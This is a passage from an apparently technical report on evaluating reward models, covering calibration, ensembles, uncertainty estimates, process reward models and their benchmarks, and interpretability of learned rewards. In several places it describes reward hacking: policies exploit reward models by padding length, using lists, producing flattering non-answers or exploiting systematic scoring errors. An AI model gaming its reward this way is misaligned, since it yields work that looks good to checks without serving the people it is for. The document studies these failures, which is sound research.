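| 75%, before correction | 0.13 | 0.253 | 0.705 |
| 50% for every pair | 0 | 0.250 | 0.693 |
| 62%, after correction | 0 | 0.236 | 0.664 |

Before correction, the model scores slightly worse on both measures than if it had predicted 50% every time, even though it usually picks the right response. Log loss penalizes confident mistakes much more than the Brier score does. A wrong prediction made with 99.9% confidence adds 6.9 to the log loss total before averaging, so a few wrong labels can dominate the result. No prediction can add more than 1 to the Brier total.

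What the probabilities refer to also matters. Frick and colleagues report a Brier score for reward models, but it evaluates their confidence when ranking language models, and it could look good even if their predictions for individual pairs of responses are poor.

### Calibration of current reward models

In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) used RewardBench 2 to measure the calibration of every Bradley-Terry reward model on its leaderboard. They converted each model's scores for a prompt's four responses into probabilities that each response was the correct one. Models with a lower expected calibration error (ECE) tended to have higher benchmark scores, but the correlation was imperfect. It was strongest for the Focus and Safety domains and weakest for mathematics and precise instructions, perhaps because one small mistake in those last two domains makes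 a response completely wrong.

These results need some caution because the paper's formula divides each raw score by the sum of the four, which doesn't give valid probabilities when some scores are negative. The procedure also doesn't correct for temperature, so a model could rank badly because of an error that dividing its scores by a single constant would fix.

*RewardUQ* found an ECE below 0.1 on the original RewardBench for reward models trained from Qwen3 networks with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. That is probably better than a typical reward model, because the experimenters had selected settings with an ECE below 0.05 on validation data. The smaller models gave many predictions near 50% and were slightly overconfident in predictions further from 50%.

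Accuracy and calibration can also improve together. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model to predict a probability for each quality rating. Its best version had an accuracy of 90.9% and an ECE of 5.2%, compared with 69.6% and 26.7% for the model without this training. These ECE figures are for three tiers of quality (bad, normal and good), so they aren't comparable with figures for pairs.

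### Divided opinion or an unsure model

A reward model's prediction of a 62% preference for one response over another can mean that people are divided 62 to 38. It can also mean that everyone prefers the same response and the model hasn't learned which one. Statisticians call the first kind of uncertainty *aleatoric* and the second *epistemic*. More training data reduces only epistemic uncertainty.

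An ordinary calibration test can't distinguish disagreement among people from a model's uncertainty about what people prefer. Suppose a model gives its choice a 62% probability on each of 100 pairs, and each pair has one label. If people divide 62 to 38 on every pair, about 62 of the labels will match the model's choice. If people are unanimous on every pair and the model picks correctly on 62, then 62 labels will also match. Separating these cases requires labels from several people for each pair.

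Which kind of uncertainty to measure depends on how the reward function will be used. Someone deciding which pairs to label next should look for uncertainty caused by too little data, because more labels can reduce it. Someone building a chatbot for users who disagree needs to know how people's preferences are divided. For this second use, Thies and colleagues describe a method by Halpern and others that trains several reward functions so that the share of them preferring a response matches the share of annotators who prefer it.

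Disagreement among readers can also make calibration on pairs misleading. Suppose half of all readers rank three responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair splits evenly, so a reward model that gives all three the same score is perfectly calibrated on pairs. But the usual extension of Bradley-Terry to three responses gives B a one-third chance of being ranked first, although no reader ranks it first. Thies and colleagues prove more generally that calibration on pairs doesn't guarantee calibration on full rankings.

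### Ensembles and the errors their members share

An *ensemble* is a set of reward models trained for the same task with some variation, such as a different random seed. The spread of their scores is used to estimate ignorance. The scores need a common zero point before their spread is measured, because preference comparisons don't determine the constant that each model adds to all its scores for a prompt. *RewardUQ* and *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) both add a training penalty that keeps the two scores in each comparison centred on zero.

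Eisenstein and colleagues tested whether reward models' scores spread further apart during optimisation. They pretrained five copies of a language model with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each copy five times as a reward model. The 25 reward models had nearly the same accuracy on held-out data. But as a policy was trained on one of them, their rankings of its outputs agreed less and less, especially when the KL penalty was weak. Reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than those from the same run.

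This disagreement helped in best-of-n sampling for summaries. Summaries chosen by the average score of five separately pretrained reward models beat the original policy's 90% of the time, as judged by a larger reward model. The figure was 87.3% when the five models shared a pretraining run and 85.3% for a single model.

The ensembles still failed to stop several kinds of reward hacking. In the preference data for a helpful assistant, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were lists. About half the answers from the policy trained on the ensemble were lists, and the same happened with three of its five members. Training on the ensemble also doubled the length of summaries. The members had learned from the same comparisons and made the same mistake on unfamiliar outputs, so their agreement was not evidence that the scores were right.

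Coste and others argued in 2023 that ensembles effectively mitigate reward hacking. Eisenstein and colleagues got more negative results, and note that they used human labels while the earlier experiments used synthetic ones. Together, the experiments suggest that high disagreement within an ensemble is a good reason for distrust, but low disagreement is weak evidence of safety.

### Reward models that output a distribution

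A single reward model can also predict a range of scores. Lou and others' URM predicts a mean and a variance for each response, and Dorka's QRM predicts several quantiles, such as the scores that 10% and 90% of ratings should fall below. The survey *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026) describes URM's variance as a measure of ambiguity in the human data, so it mainly estimates how much raters disagree.

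Variance in the scores pulls predicted preferences towards 50%. If one response scores 1.1 higher than another, the predicted chance that people prefer it is 75% if the scores are exact, but only about 62% if the gap has a standard deviation of 3.2. To test the predicted variance, an evaluator can collect many ratings per response and check whether raters disagree more about responses with a high predicted variance. If the model predicts quantiles, about 90% of ratings should fall below the predicted 90th percentile.

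Passing these tests on familiar responses gives little assurance about unfamiliar ones. The variance is another output of the network, and training does not force it to rise on inputs unlike the training data.

### Bayesian last layers

A Bayesian last layer is designed to estimate ignorance. The developer keeps most of the network fixed and treats only the weights of the final layer as uncertain. If z is the list of internal features that the network computes for a response, the version in *RewardUQ* gives the uncertainty as

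u = √(zᵀH⁻¹z), with H = sum over training pairs of (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ + λI

where z⁺ and z⁻ are the features of the preferred and rejected responses, and λ sets how uncertain the weights are before training. Suppose 100 training pairs differ by one unit of length and none differ in flattery. With λ = 1, one unit of length has an uncertainty of 0.1, and one unit of flattery has an uncertainty of 1. Uncertainty therefore rises for a kind of difference that the training data didn't cover, provided that the network has a feature for it.

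The uncertainty estimate is less helpful when a policy exaggerates a familiar feature, such as length. Suppose a very long response has ten units of length and an uncertainty of about 1, while an ordinary response has one unit and an uncertainty of about 0.1. If each unit adds 0.5 to the score and a developer subtracts twice the uncertainty, the very long response scores 5 − 2 = 3 and the ordinary one scores 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, so the penalised score still rewards excessive length.

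*RewardUQ* compared this method with ensembles and with dropout, which runs one network several times with random parts switched off. It converted each uncertainty into an interval around the score. For example, if two responses score 2.0 ± 0.4 and 1.2 ± 0.3, the first has a 69% probability of winning, with bounds of 52% and 82%. The score intervals don't overlap, so this counts as a confident prediction. Bounds of 0% and 100% would never be wrong, so the comparison also rewarded confident correct predictions and penalised confident mistakes.

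The Bayesian layer did best in most settings, but not all. The starting network often mattered more than the method, and the Bayesian layer and small ensembles built on a fixed network did better when that network was already a good reward model. The study didn't use any of the methods to train a policy, so it doesn't show how they behave under optimisation.

### Confidence of generative judges

An evaluator can ask a generative judge to state its confidence in words, read the probability of the token that expresses the verdict, sample several verdicts and count how many agree, or train a probe on the judge's internal activations. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that a model's token probabilities can be well calibrated while its stated confidence isn't, or the reverse.

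Stated confidence is usually too high, according to *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), but it can still be better calibrated than token probabilities. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) compared the two on 490 pairs and found an average error per bin of 0.12 for stated probabilities and 0.27 for token probabilities. Most of the token probabilities were above 80% or below 20%. The stated probabilities also had some large errors, and when the judge gave response A an average 69% chance of winning, A won only 46% of the time.

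Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, trained probes to predict whether a judge's verdict was correct. They trained the probes on the human votes and checkable answers that Frick and colleagues had collected, then tested them on two benchmarks outside the training data. The table shows the ECE for a 70-billion-parameter Llama judge.

| Test data | Stated confidence | Agreement among ten verdicts | Probe |
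|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable answers | 0.131 | 0.202 | 0.025 |
| Human votes | 0.121 | 0.223 | 0.047 |
| JudgeBench (unfamiliar) | 0.145 | 0.224 | 0.077 |
| RewardBench (unfamiliar) | 0.045 | 0.041 | 0.067 |

The probe was the best calibrated of the three on JudgeBench, but its calibration error there was three times as large as on checkable answers. It was the worst calibrated on RewardBench, probably because that benchmark is easy. A judge that always reports 95% confidence looks well calibrated on a test where it is right 93% of the time and badly overconfident on one where it is right 70% of the time. A low ECE on an easy test is therefore weak evidence of good calibration on hard cases.

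A judge's repeated verdicts, like the members of an ensemble, can agree and still be wrong, because the judge can repeat the same mistake. To save computation, the system in *Reason Only When Needed* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) accepts an answer without further reasoning if at least 80% of a model's parallel answers match it. This happened for about 58% of benchmark samples. An evaluator of such a system should check accuracy on the accepted samples separately, because the system does no further reasoning that could correct mistakes in them.

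A judge can also decline to answer when it is unsure. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) asks the judge to compare two responses in both orders and averages the probabilities. If the judge gives response A an 80% chance of being better when A comes first and 40% when it comes second, the average is 60%, and the judge may abstain. *SCOPE* sets the threshold for abstaining so that at most 10% of accepted verdicts should be wrong, and reports measured error rates of 9.7% to 9.9%. The guarantee requires new pairs to resemble the labelled pairs used to set the threshold. A policy in training breaks this assumption as its outputs change.

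### Calibration on the outputs that training favours

A reward model can have a very low ECE and still make a serious error. The flattering non-answer described earlier makes up one response in 1,000 but wins best-of-1,000 sampling on 63% of prompts. Suppose the reward model gives it a 99% chance of beating any other response, although people never prefer it, and the model's other predictions are all calibrated. On random pairs, which rarely include the non-answer, the ECE is at most 0.002. If the evaluator instead compares each response chosen by best-of-1,000 sampling with a typical one, the ECE is at least 0.6.

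A better test therefore uses responses from several stages of optimisation, such as the best of 1, 16 and 256 samples, or outputs saved at intervals during training. People compare a sample of responses from each stage with typical responses, and the evaluator draws a separate reliability diagram for each stage. If predictions made with 90% confidence are correct 88% of the time at the start and 60% later, a temperature fitted at the start will be wrong for the later stages.

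The same labels can test the uncertainty estimate. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) ranks test samples by estimated uncertainty and measures the prediction error on the least uncertain half. If the estimate is useful, that half should have clearly smaller errors than the rest. An evaluator can repeat this at each stage and read the responses that have high scores and low uncertainty but that people judged to be poor. An uncertainty penalty would barely lower the scores of these responses, so training would keep favouring them.

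## Testing reward models that score reasoning step by step

A score for a whole response doesn't show where the response went wrong. For mathematics and other tasks with long chains of reasoning, developers also train *process reward models*, which score each step of a solution, unlike *outcome reward models*, which score only the finished solution. Before testing a process reward model, an evaluator has to know what its step scores are supposed to mean, because a score that is correct under one meaning can be wrong under another.

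### What a step score can mean

A step score may mean that the step is correct, that success is still likely from that point, or that the step made progress, and each meaning needs different labels.

Correctness labels usually come from people. For PRM800K, a 2023 dataset by Lightman and others, annotators rated steps in solutions to mathematics problems as good, neutral or bad. A language model can rate steps the same way at lower cost.

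Labels for the chance of success can be produced without annotators. In *Math-Shepherd*, Peiyi Wang, Lei Li and colleagues (2023) had a language model write eight continuations from the end of each step, then checked how many reached the known answer. The *soft* label is the share that did, and the *hard* label is 1 if any did and 0 otherwise.

*Rewarding Progress* (2024) instead labels a step by how much it changes the chance of success. It estimates that chance with a different model from the one the rewards will guide.

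The three kinds of label can disagree even on a very short solution. Suppose a model has to find the area of a rectangle measuring 3 by 6 metres, and writes:

1. The sides are 3 and 6 metres long.
2. The area is the sum of all four sides, 3 + 6 + 3 + 6.
3. The sum is 18, so the area is 18 square metres.

The answer is right only because this rectangle's area and perimeter happen to be the same number. Suppose also that six of eight continuations succeed from the question alone.

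| Step | Correct? | Continuations that succeed | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 6 of 8 | 0 |
| 2 | No | 8 of 8 | +0.25 |
| 3 | Debatable | 8 of 8 | 0 |

Step 2 is clearly wrong, but it has a perfect success rate and is the only step that made progress. Step 3 is debatable because its arithmetic is right but its premise is wrong. The annotators for *AutoPRM* (2024) looked for the first significant error and marked the steps after it as incorrect. Other developers leave those later steps out of the training data.

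Correctness labels also follow different rules. Under the criteria in *VersaPRM* (2025), a step with a logical approach can be good even if it leads in the wrong direction. A step that would take extensive effort to verify counts as bad, even if it is true.

### Why labels from continuations are noisy

A hard label depends on the ability of the model that writes the continuations. If a step is correct but the problem is so difficult that the model finishes it successfully only 10% of the time, there is a 43% chance (0.9⁸) that all eight continuations fail and the step gets a label of 0. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a model that guesses has a 90% chance of choosing the right answer at least once in eight attempts, so even a nonsensical step will usually get a label of 1.

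Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, reduced this noise by keeping a solution only if the labels from continuations and from a language model judge placed the first error at the same step. About 40% of their 860,000 solutions remained. A reward model trained on these was about as good at locating errors as one trained on the judge's labels for the whole set, and much better than one trained on the continuation labels alone.

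Noisy labels can still be useful for training a policy. Peiyi Wang and colleagues used PPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that initially solved 77.9% of GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Training with step rewards learned from continuations raised its score to 84.1%, compared with 81.8% for training with an outcome reward model. But these results measure only final answers, so they don't show whether the policy's reasoning improved.

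### Finding the first error

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is the most widely used test of step correctness. It contains 3,400 solutions, written by twelve open-source language models, to problems from four datasets ranging from GSM8K to the Olympiad-level Omni-MATH. Experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics marked the first wrong step in each solution or judged the whole solution sound. A reward model's answer on a flawed solution counts as correct only if it picks the same step as the experts.

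If a is accuracy on flawed solutions and b is accuracy on sound ones, the score is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

A model that is right on 40% of flawed solutions and 90% of sound ones has an average accuracy of 65%, but its F1 is 2 × 40 × 90 / 130 = 55.4. A model with 65% accuracy on each would have an F1 of 65. A model that never reports an error is right on every sound solution and wrong on every flawed one, so its average accuracy is 50% and its F1 is 0.

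The labels are probably more reliable than most, but they leave out the cases annotators disagreed on most. Zheng and colleagues had up to five people annotate each solution and discarded about 30% of the solutions, mostly because no three annotators agreed. The first three annotators all agreed on only 47.8% of even the flawed Omni-MATH solutions that were kept.

When a reward model outputs numbers instead of labeling steps right or wrong, the evaluator also has to choose a threshold below which a step counts as wrong. Zheng and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the best F1 on GSM8K and used it on all four datasets. This slightly inflates the model's F1 on GSM8K, which makes up a quarter of the final average, and a threshold that suits easy problems may not suit hard ones. For some models, *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) applies the threshold to the change in score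 since the previous step. This makes sense for a model that predicts success, since a sudden drop is a better sign of an error than a low score on a hard problem.

### Testing different kinds of error

Song, Su and colleagues (2025) built *PRMBench* to test which kinds of error reward models miss. They took correct solutions from PRM800K and had GPT-4o rewrite most of them to introduce particular faults, such as contradictions, missing conditions or redundant steps. The benchmark has 6,216 cases in nine categories. Its score combines an F1 for detecting bad steps with an F1 for recognising good ones, and random guessing scores 50.

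People scored 83.8, while the best language models scored 68.8 and the best process reward model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, scored 68.2. Some reward models marked almost every step as good. ReasonEval-7B, for example, correctly classified 95.5% of good steps but only 21.2% of bad ones.

A model can score low in one category because its definition of a good step differs from the benchmark's. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 73.7 on steps that contradict known facts, but only 50.4 on redundant steps. A redundant step can be true, so a model trained to judge correctness should give it a high score. The low score on redundancy matters to a developer who wants concise solutions, but it isn't evidence that the model misses mistakes in reasoning.

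Because PRMBench reuses solutions from PRM800K, a reward model trained on that dataset may have seen the originals. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) therefore excludes all such models from its PRMBench results. The errors in rewritten solutions may also differ from natural mistakes. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) addresses a related problem in training data by using symbolic verification to build flawed reasoning chains with a known first error position.

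### How best-of-n can reward outcome scoring

Before ProcessBench, researchers mostly tested process reward models by best-of-n selection, counting how often the highest-scoring solution had the right answer. Zhang and colleagues compared this test with ProcessBench by training the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on different labels.

| Source of labels | Labelled solutions | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
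|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations, Math-Shepherd data | 440,000 | 64.3 | 28.9 |
| Continuations, their own data | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| Language model judge | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| People, PRM800K | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |

In the last three rows, the two tests give opposite rankings. The best-of-8 results are too close to be good evidence for continuation labels, and choosing the most common of the eight answers scored 66.2%, higher than any of the reward models. The stronger conclusion is that a 16-point difference in the ability to locate errors barely showed up in the best-of-8 results.

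Suppose, as an extreme case, that a reward model gives every intermediate step the same high score and scores the last step by whether the final answer is right. If it always recognises the right answer, it would get a perfect best-of-n result but fail on nearly every flawed solution in ProcessBench, because it could locate an error only in the last step.

Best-of-n evaluation counts choosing a solution with the right answer as a success, even if the reasoning contains an error. Among ProcessBench solutions with the right answer, 3.5% of those for GSM8K and 51.8% of those for Omni-MATH contain an error. Of the 259 flawed Omni-MATH solutions with right answers, the reward model trained on Math-Shepherd data located the error in 1.2%, and the one trained on PRM800K located it in 28.2%.

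Zhang and colleagues also found that four public reward models gave their lowest score to the last step in over 40% of solutions. If the lowest score were equally likely to fall on any step, it would fall on the last step of a seven-step solution 14% of the time. A low score on the last step is sometimes deserved, since that is where a wrong answer appears, but the pattern suggests that these models rely heavily on the answer. This fits their finding that an outcome reward model, given each solution one more step at a time, scored 38.9 on ProcessBench, higher than several models built to score steps.

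Song and colleagues found almost no relationship between PRMBench scores and best-of-8 accuracy for seven reward models, with an average rank correlation of −0.05. The best-of-8 accuracies were all between 72.7% and 75.1%, so their order may be mostly due to chance. Best-of-n is a reasonable test if the developer only wants right answers, but it doesn't show that a reward model can check a proof, or that a policy trained on its step scores will reason soundly.

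### Combining step scores

Best-of-n needs one score per solution, so the developer has to combine the step scores. The common choices are the lowest score, the product of all the scores, and the last score. They can each choose a different solution:

| Solution | Step scores | Minimum | Product | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8, 0.8 | 0.80 | **0.64** | 0.80 |
| B | Ten scores of 0.9 | **0.90** | 0.35 | 0.90 |
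| C | 0.5, 0.6, 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.29 | **0.98** |

Multiplying the step scores penalises longer solutions. Some penalty is fair if each score is the probability that a step is correct given that the earlier ones are, because the product is then the probability that the whole solution is correct. But if the model never gives a sound step more than 0.95, a sound solution with 20 steps can't score above 0.36. Taking the minimum score has a weaker version of the same problem, because a longer solution has more chances to include an unusually low score. Using only the last score doesn't directly penalise length.

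Multiplying the scores makes little sense when each one is a chance of success. If that chance is 50% after each of three steps, the solution has a 50% chance of success, but multiplying gives 12.5%. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend the last score for models trained on continuations, and the product or minimum for models trained on judgments of correctness.

Their detailed results support this only in part. In the best-of-8 test above, the choice of rule determined which of two otherwise similar reward models came out ahead:

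| Rule | Trained on Math-Shepherd data | Trained on PRM800K |
|---|---|---|
| Last | 65.4 | 64.7 |
| Product | 64.3 | 64.9 |
| Minimum | 64.9 | 65.6 |

But two other public models trained on continuations did better with the product than with the last score. The first model's advantage from using the last score also disappeared when a larger policy wrote the solutions. An evaluator should report all three rules, or choose one on separate problems before running the test.

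Policy-gradient training usually adds step rewards together, as in the formal definition in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026). This can reverse the effect of length by favoring longer solutions. Ten steps that score 0.9 each total 9, while two that score 0.8 each total 1.6, so a policy could gain by padding its solutions. Progress rewards avoid this because their intermediate terms cancel when added, as in potential shaping. Their total is the final chance of success minus the initial one, and a step that leaves that chance unchanged gets zero reward.

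### Calibration of step scores

If a step score is meant to estimate the probability of success, an evaluator can test it by sampling many continuations from that step and comparing the score with the share that succeed. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) did this and found that process reward models consistently overestimated success. The errors were larger for solutions written by weaker language models and for hard competition problems from AIME.

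A single score can't be calibrated for every policy, because the same half-finished solution may be easy for one model to complete and hard for another. Fine-tuning the reward models on measured success rates brought their average error close to zero.

A system that uses step scores to decide how many solutions to sample can sample too few if the scores are too high. If each attempt has a 90% chance of success, two independent attempts give a 99% chance that at least one succeeds. If the true chance is 30%, two attempts give only 51%, and reaching 99% takes 13. *Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026) estimates a range for the chance of success, so that a system can plan for the lower end. This substantially improved calibration for reward models that already ranked solutions reliably.

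The test is unfair to a model that scores correctness. A score of 0.95 for a correct step may be accurate even if the policy solves the problem only 20% of the time. *Know What You Don't Know* found that the Qwen model was poorly calibrated before recalibration. This may be partly because its developers trained it to judge correctness rather than to predict the policy's success. Human judgments of the steps are the right comparison for such a model.

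### Tests beyond mathematics

Step-level tests now cover many subjects besides mathematics. According to the survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), MR-Ben includes mathematics, logic, physics, chemistry, medicine, biology and code. *BioPRM* (2026) checks laboratory protocols, with a verdict and an error type for each step and a separate verdict on the whole protocol.

Scores with the same name may not be comparable across tests. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) trained a process reward model for writing software tests that expose bugs. It reports 77.1% accuracy and an F1 of 79.7 on steps with human-verified labels. This F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and the two figures imply that about 57% of the steps belong to the positive class. A model that put every step in that class would have an F1 of about 73,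 whereas a model that approved every step on ProcessBench would have an F1 of 0.

In problems with images, a step can follow logically from a misreading of the image. *Grounding the Score* (2026) tested models on VisualProcessBench, which labels each step's correctness. Many general models judged the steps better when the system first checked the solution's claims about the image, so part of their error came from perception rather than reasoning.

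In tests of AI agents, a step is an action, and researchers often measure only whether the agent completes its task. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) used a language model to choose the best of several proposed actions at each step. Increasing the number of proposals per step from one to nine raised the success rate by 7 points on TauBench, to 55.7%, and by 4.5 points on Terminal-Bench, to 54.3%. The verifier's choices evidently helped, but success rates don't measure whether it scored individual actions correctly.

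### Process reward models and judges that reason first

A generative judge, unlike most process reward models, can reason in writing before it gives a verdict. The table compares the two approaches, using results from Zhang et al. and Song et al. For best-of-8, the judges compared solutions in pairs in a knockout tournament.

| Model | Type | ProcessBench | PRMBench | Best-of-8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
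| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Process reward model | 73.5 | 65.5 | 67.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Process reward model | 78.3 | 68.2 | 69.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Judge | 61.2 | – | 66.6 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Reasoning judge | 71.5 | 63.6 | 67.6 |
| o1-mini | Reasoning judge | 87.9 | 68.8 | – |

Training a specialised model clearly helped. Even the smaller of the two Qwen reward models scored 12 points higher on ProcessBench than Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the judge used to help filter the training data for both. Part of this lead may reflect familiarity with the benchmark, because members of the same team built it and the reward models, and eight of the twelve language models that generated the test solutions were Qwen models.

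The reasoning model o1-mini was much better than the larger process reward model at locating errors, especially in hard problems, leading by 6 points on GSM8K and 11 on Omni-MATH. On PRMBench the two were about equal, although Song and colleagues ran o1-mini on only 394 cases. o1-mini was 15 points better at spotting redundant steps, while the process reward model was 6 points better at spotting subtly altered statements.

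These models are old by now, but *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (September 2026) still found Qwen2.5-Math-PRM the strongest overall on ProcessBench among the process reward models it compared. Meanwhile, general reasoning models have improved greatly, so judges probably have a larger lead in locating errors now, but there seems to be no direct comparison of current models.

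Process reward models still need less computation than judges. Choosing among eight solutions by tournament takes seven written comparisons, while a process reward model reads each solution once. In the best-of-8 test, the larger process reward model also chose right answers more often than either judge. These advantages make process reward models attractive for training, which requires scoring a very large number of solutions. However, *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a policy trained directly on their scores can learn to exploit their systematic errors.

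The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes some newer process reward models that combine the two approaches by writing an analysis before scoring each step. Evaluators can check this analysis as well as the score. ProcessBench checks only the verdict, so a model that rejects the faulty step for a false reason is still counted as correct.

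## Inspecting reward networks in games and robotics

In games and robotics, the input to a reward function is usually a short list of numbers, such as joint angles and speeds, or an image of the screen. An evaluator can plot the scores for these inputs, or change one part of an input and see how the score changes. This can reveal a fault before anyone trains a policy, and the evaluator can do it without knowing the true reward.

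### Score maps, saliency maps and high-scoring inputs

The simplest way to inspect a reward network is to plot its rewards. In a grid world, one picture can show the reward for every possible move. When there are too many states for this, the evaluator can plot the reward against two important variables, or against time along a trajectory. The plot over time covers only the states on that trajectory, so plotting an expert's trajectory won't reveal an overrated state that experts never visit, like the mirage in PointMaze.

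A *saliency map* shows how sensitive the score is to each part of the input. It is usually computed from the gradient, which is the change in score per unit change in each pixel or sensor reading. Single pixels rarely matter in a large image, so an *occlusion map* blurs one region at a time and records how much the score changes. Both maps show where the network is sensitive, but not what it computes from that region. Gradients describe only the effect of tiny changes, and blurring can produce images unlike any in the training data. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed how researchers use saliency maps to explain game-playing agents and found that the explanations were often unfalsifiable and could be highly subjective. They recommend using the maps as a source of hypotheses.

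An evaluator can also look for the inputs that the reward network scores highest, either by sorting recorded states or by adjusting an input until its score stops rising. Sorting finds only faults that appear in the recordings. Adjusting an input can reveal others, but the game might never display the resulting image.

If the true reward is known, a scatter plot of learned return against true return shows how well the learned reward ranks whole trajectories. A tight diagonal is evidence of good ranking only for the kinds of trajectory in the plot. Reward shaping can scatter the points harmlessly if the trajectories start in different states.

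### What the networks turned out to use

Michaud, Gleave and Russell believed their 2020 paper, *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, was the first to apply neural network interpretability methods to reward functions. They trained networks to reproduce a known reward on transitions from an expert policy, which should be easier than learning a reward from people's choices.

In Michaud and colleagues' first environment, an agent had to reach a goal block in one of two corners of an 11-by-11 image. The true reward was 1 if the agent covered the goal and 0 otherwise. A programmer would compute this by finding the goal in the image before the move and checking whether the agent covers that spot afterwards. But the saliency maps showed that the network was sensitive almost entirely to the image after the move. The researchers guessed that it had learned the shortcut of outputting 0 if a goal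 block was visible and 1 if none was.

They tested this guess with images they made by hand. The network's output was close to 1 with no goal block, close to 0 with two goal blocks and the agent covering one of them, and negative with many goal blocks. They had used the saliency map to decide where to look, but needed these images to confirm the rule.

The wrong rule did little harm in a new environment with goals in both corners. The network gave about 0 for reaching a goal and slightly less for anything else, so reaching a goal was still the best option. Policies trained on the learned reward therefore did almost as well as those trained on the true one. The rule would fail badly in an environment with an object that removed all the goals, because the agent would earn reward for touching that object.

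The other experiments used two Atari games. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, the occlusion maps showed that the network depended mostly on the position of the ball. In Seaquest, it depended mostly on the score display, which changes at the same moment as the reward, so the network only had to detect a change in those pixels. The score display in Breakout changes one step too late to be useful.

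Hiding the display made the Seaquest network's output much noisier but didn't change the Breakout network's output. Michaud and colleagues then used these networks, which they had trained with the display visible, to train policies with and without it.

| Game | Return, trained on true reward | Return, trained on learned reward | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, score visible | 360.3 | 141.9 | 39% |
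| Breakout, score hidden | 258.5 | 90.1 | 35% |
| Seaquest, score visible | 1746 | 712 | 41% |
| Seaquest, score hidden | 934 | 540 | 58% |

Without its main feature, the Seaquest network did no worse relative to the true reward. Occlusion had correctly predicted that the network's output would change, but not what would happen to the policy. Michaud and colleagues conclude that these methods flag many changes that don't matter, and they also warn that a map that shows no problems doesn't guarantee a sound reward.

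### Simplifying a reward before plotting it

Potential shaping can make a score map unreadable without changing which policy is best. Suppose a grid has three squares in a row, A, B and C, and the agent can stay or move to a neighbouring square. The true reward is 1 for every move that ends in C, and the discount factor is 0.5. Shaping this reward with potentials of −2 at A, 4 at B and 6 at C gives the middle column of this table.

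| Move | Shaped reward | After preprocessing |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 1 | 0 |
| A to B | 4 | 0 |
| B to A | −5 | 0 |
| Stay in B | −2 | 0 |
| B to C | 0 | 1 |
| C to B | −4 | 0 |
| Stay in C | −2 | 1 |

Starting from A, the agent gets a return of 3 by going to C and staying there, but only 2 by staying in A. Someone reading the shaped rewards might instead think that the agent should stay in A and avoid C.

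*Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (Jenner and Gleave, 2022) proposes searching for the simplest equivalent reward and plotting it. The method adds shaping with an adjustable potential for each state, then chooses the potentials that minimise an objective. This can be the average size of the rewards, which favours rewards that are mostly zero, or the average change between consecutive rewards, which favours smooth ones. The method needs only the reward function's outputs, so it works with any kind of network.

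In the three-square grid, the sizes of the shaped rewards add up to 18. No choice of potentials brings this total below 2, and only the original reward has a total of 2, so the method recovers that reward exactly.

Preprocessing can also make a reward harder to read. Suppose the learned reward has a fault and gives an extra point for staying in B. Three moves then earn 1 each and the rest earn 0, which is easy to understand. But the version with the lowest total gives −⅓ for staying in A, −1 for moving from B to A, ⅓ for staying in B and ⅔ for staying in C. The fault is still there but is no longer obvious from the numbers. Jenner and Gleave suggest showing the user the results of several cost functions, and including the unprocessed reward as well seems sensible.

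On 10-by-10 grids with hand-written rewards, preprocessing removed even random shaping and recovered something close to the original reward. It worked less well on learned rewards. Those learned from preferences still looked very noisy, though the goal was often somewhat easier to see, and those learned by adversarial inverse reinforcement learning were even further from the true reward. In mountain car, where an underpowered car has to climb a hill, preprocessing made the plots of learned rewards considerably simpler but left some noise. This noise was probably real error in the learned rewards, because the same preprocessing had produced clean plots from shaped copies of the true reward.

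The simplified reward is only for interpreting the original. Shaping can make a reward easier or harder to optimise, so a policy trained on the original may behave differently from what the simplified plot suggests.

### Accurate reward models that rely on the wrong features

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied *reward misidentification*, their term for when a reward model does well on held-out comparisons but leads to bad policies. They used three simulated robot tasks: reaching a target, feeding a patient with a spoon, and scratching a patient's itch. For each task, they trained a reward model on 52,326 comparisons labelled using the true reward, then trained policies on both the learned and the true reward.

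| Task | Test accuracy | Success, trained on true reward | Success, trained on learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 82.7% | 10.0% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 99.0% | 60.3% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 97.0% | 1.3% |

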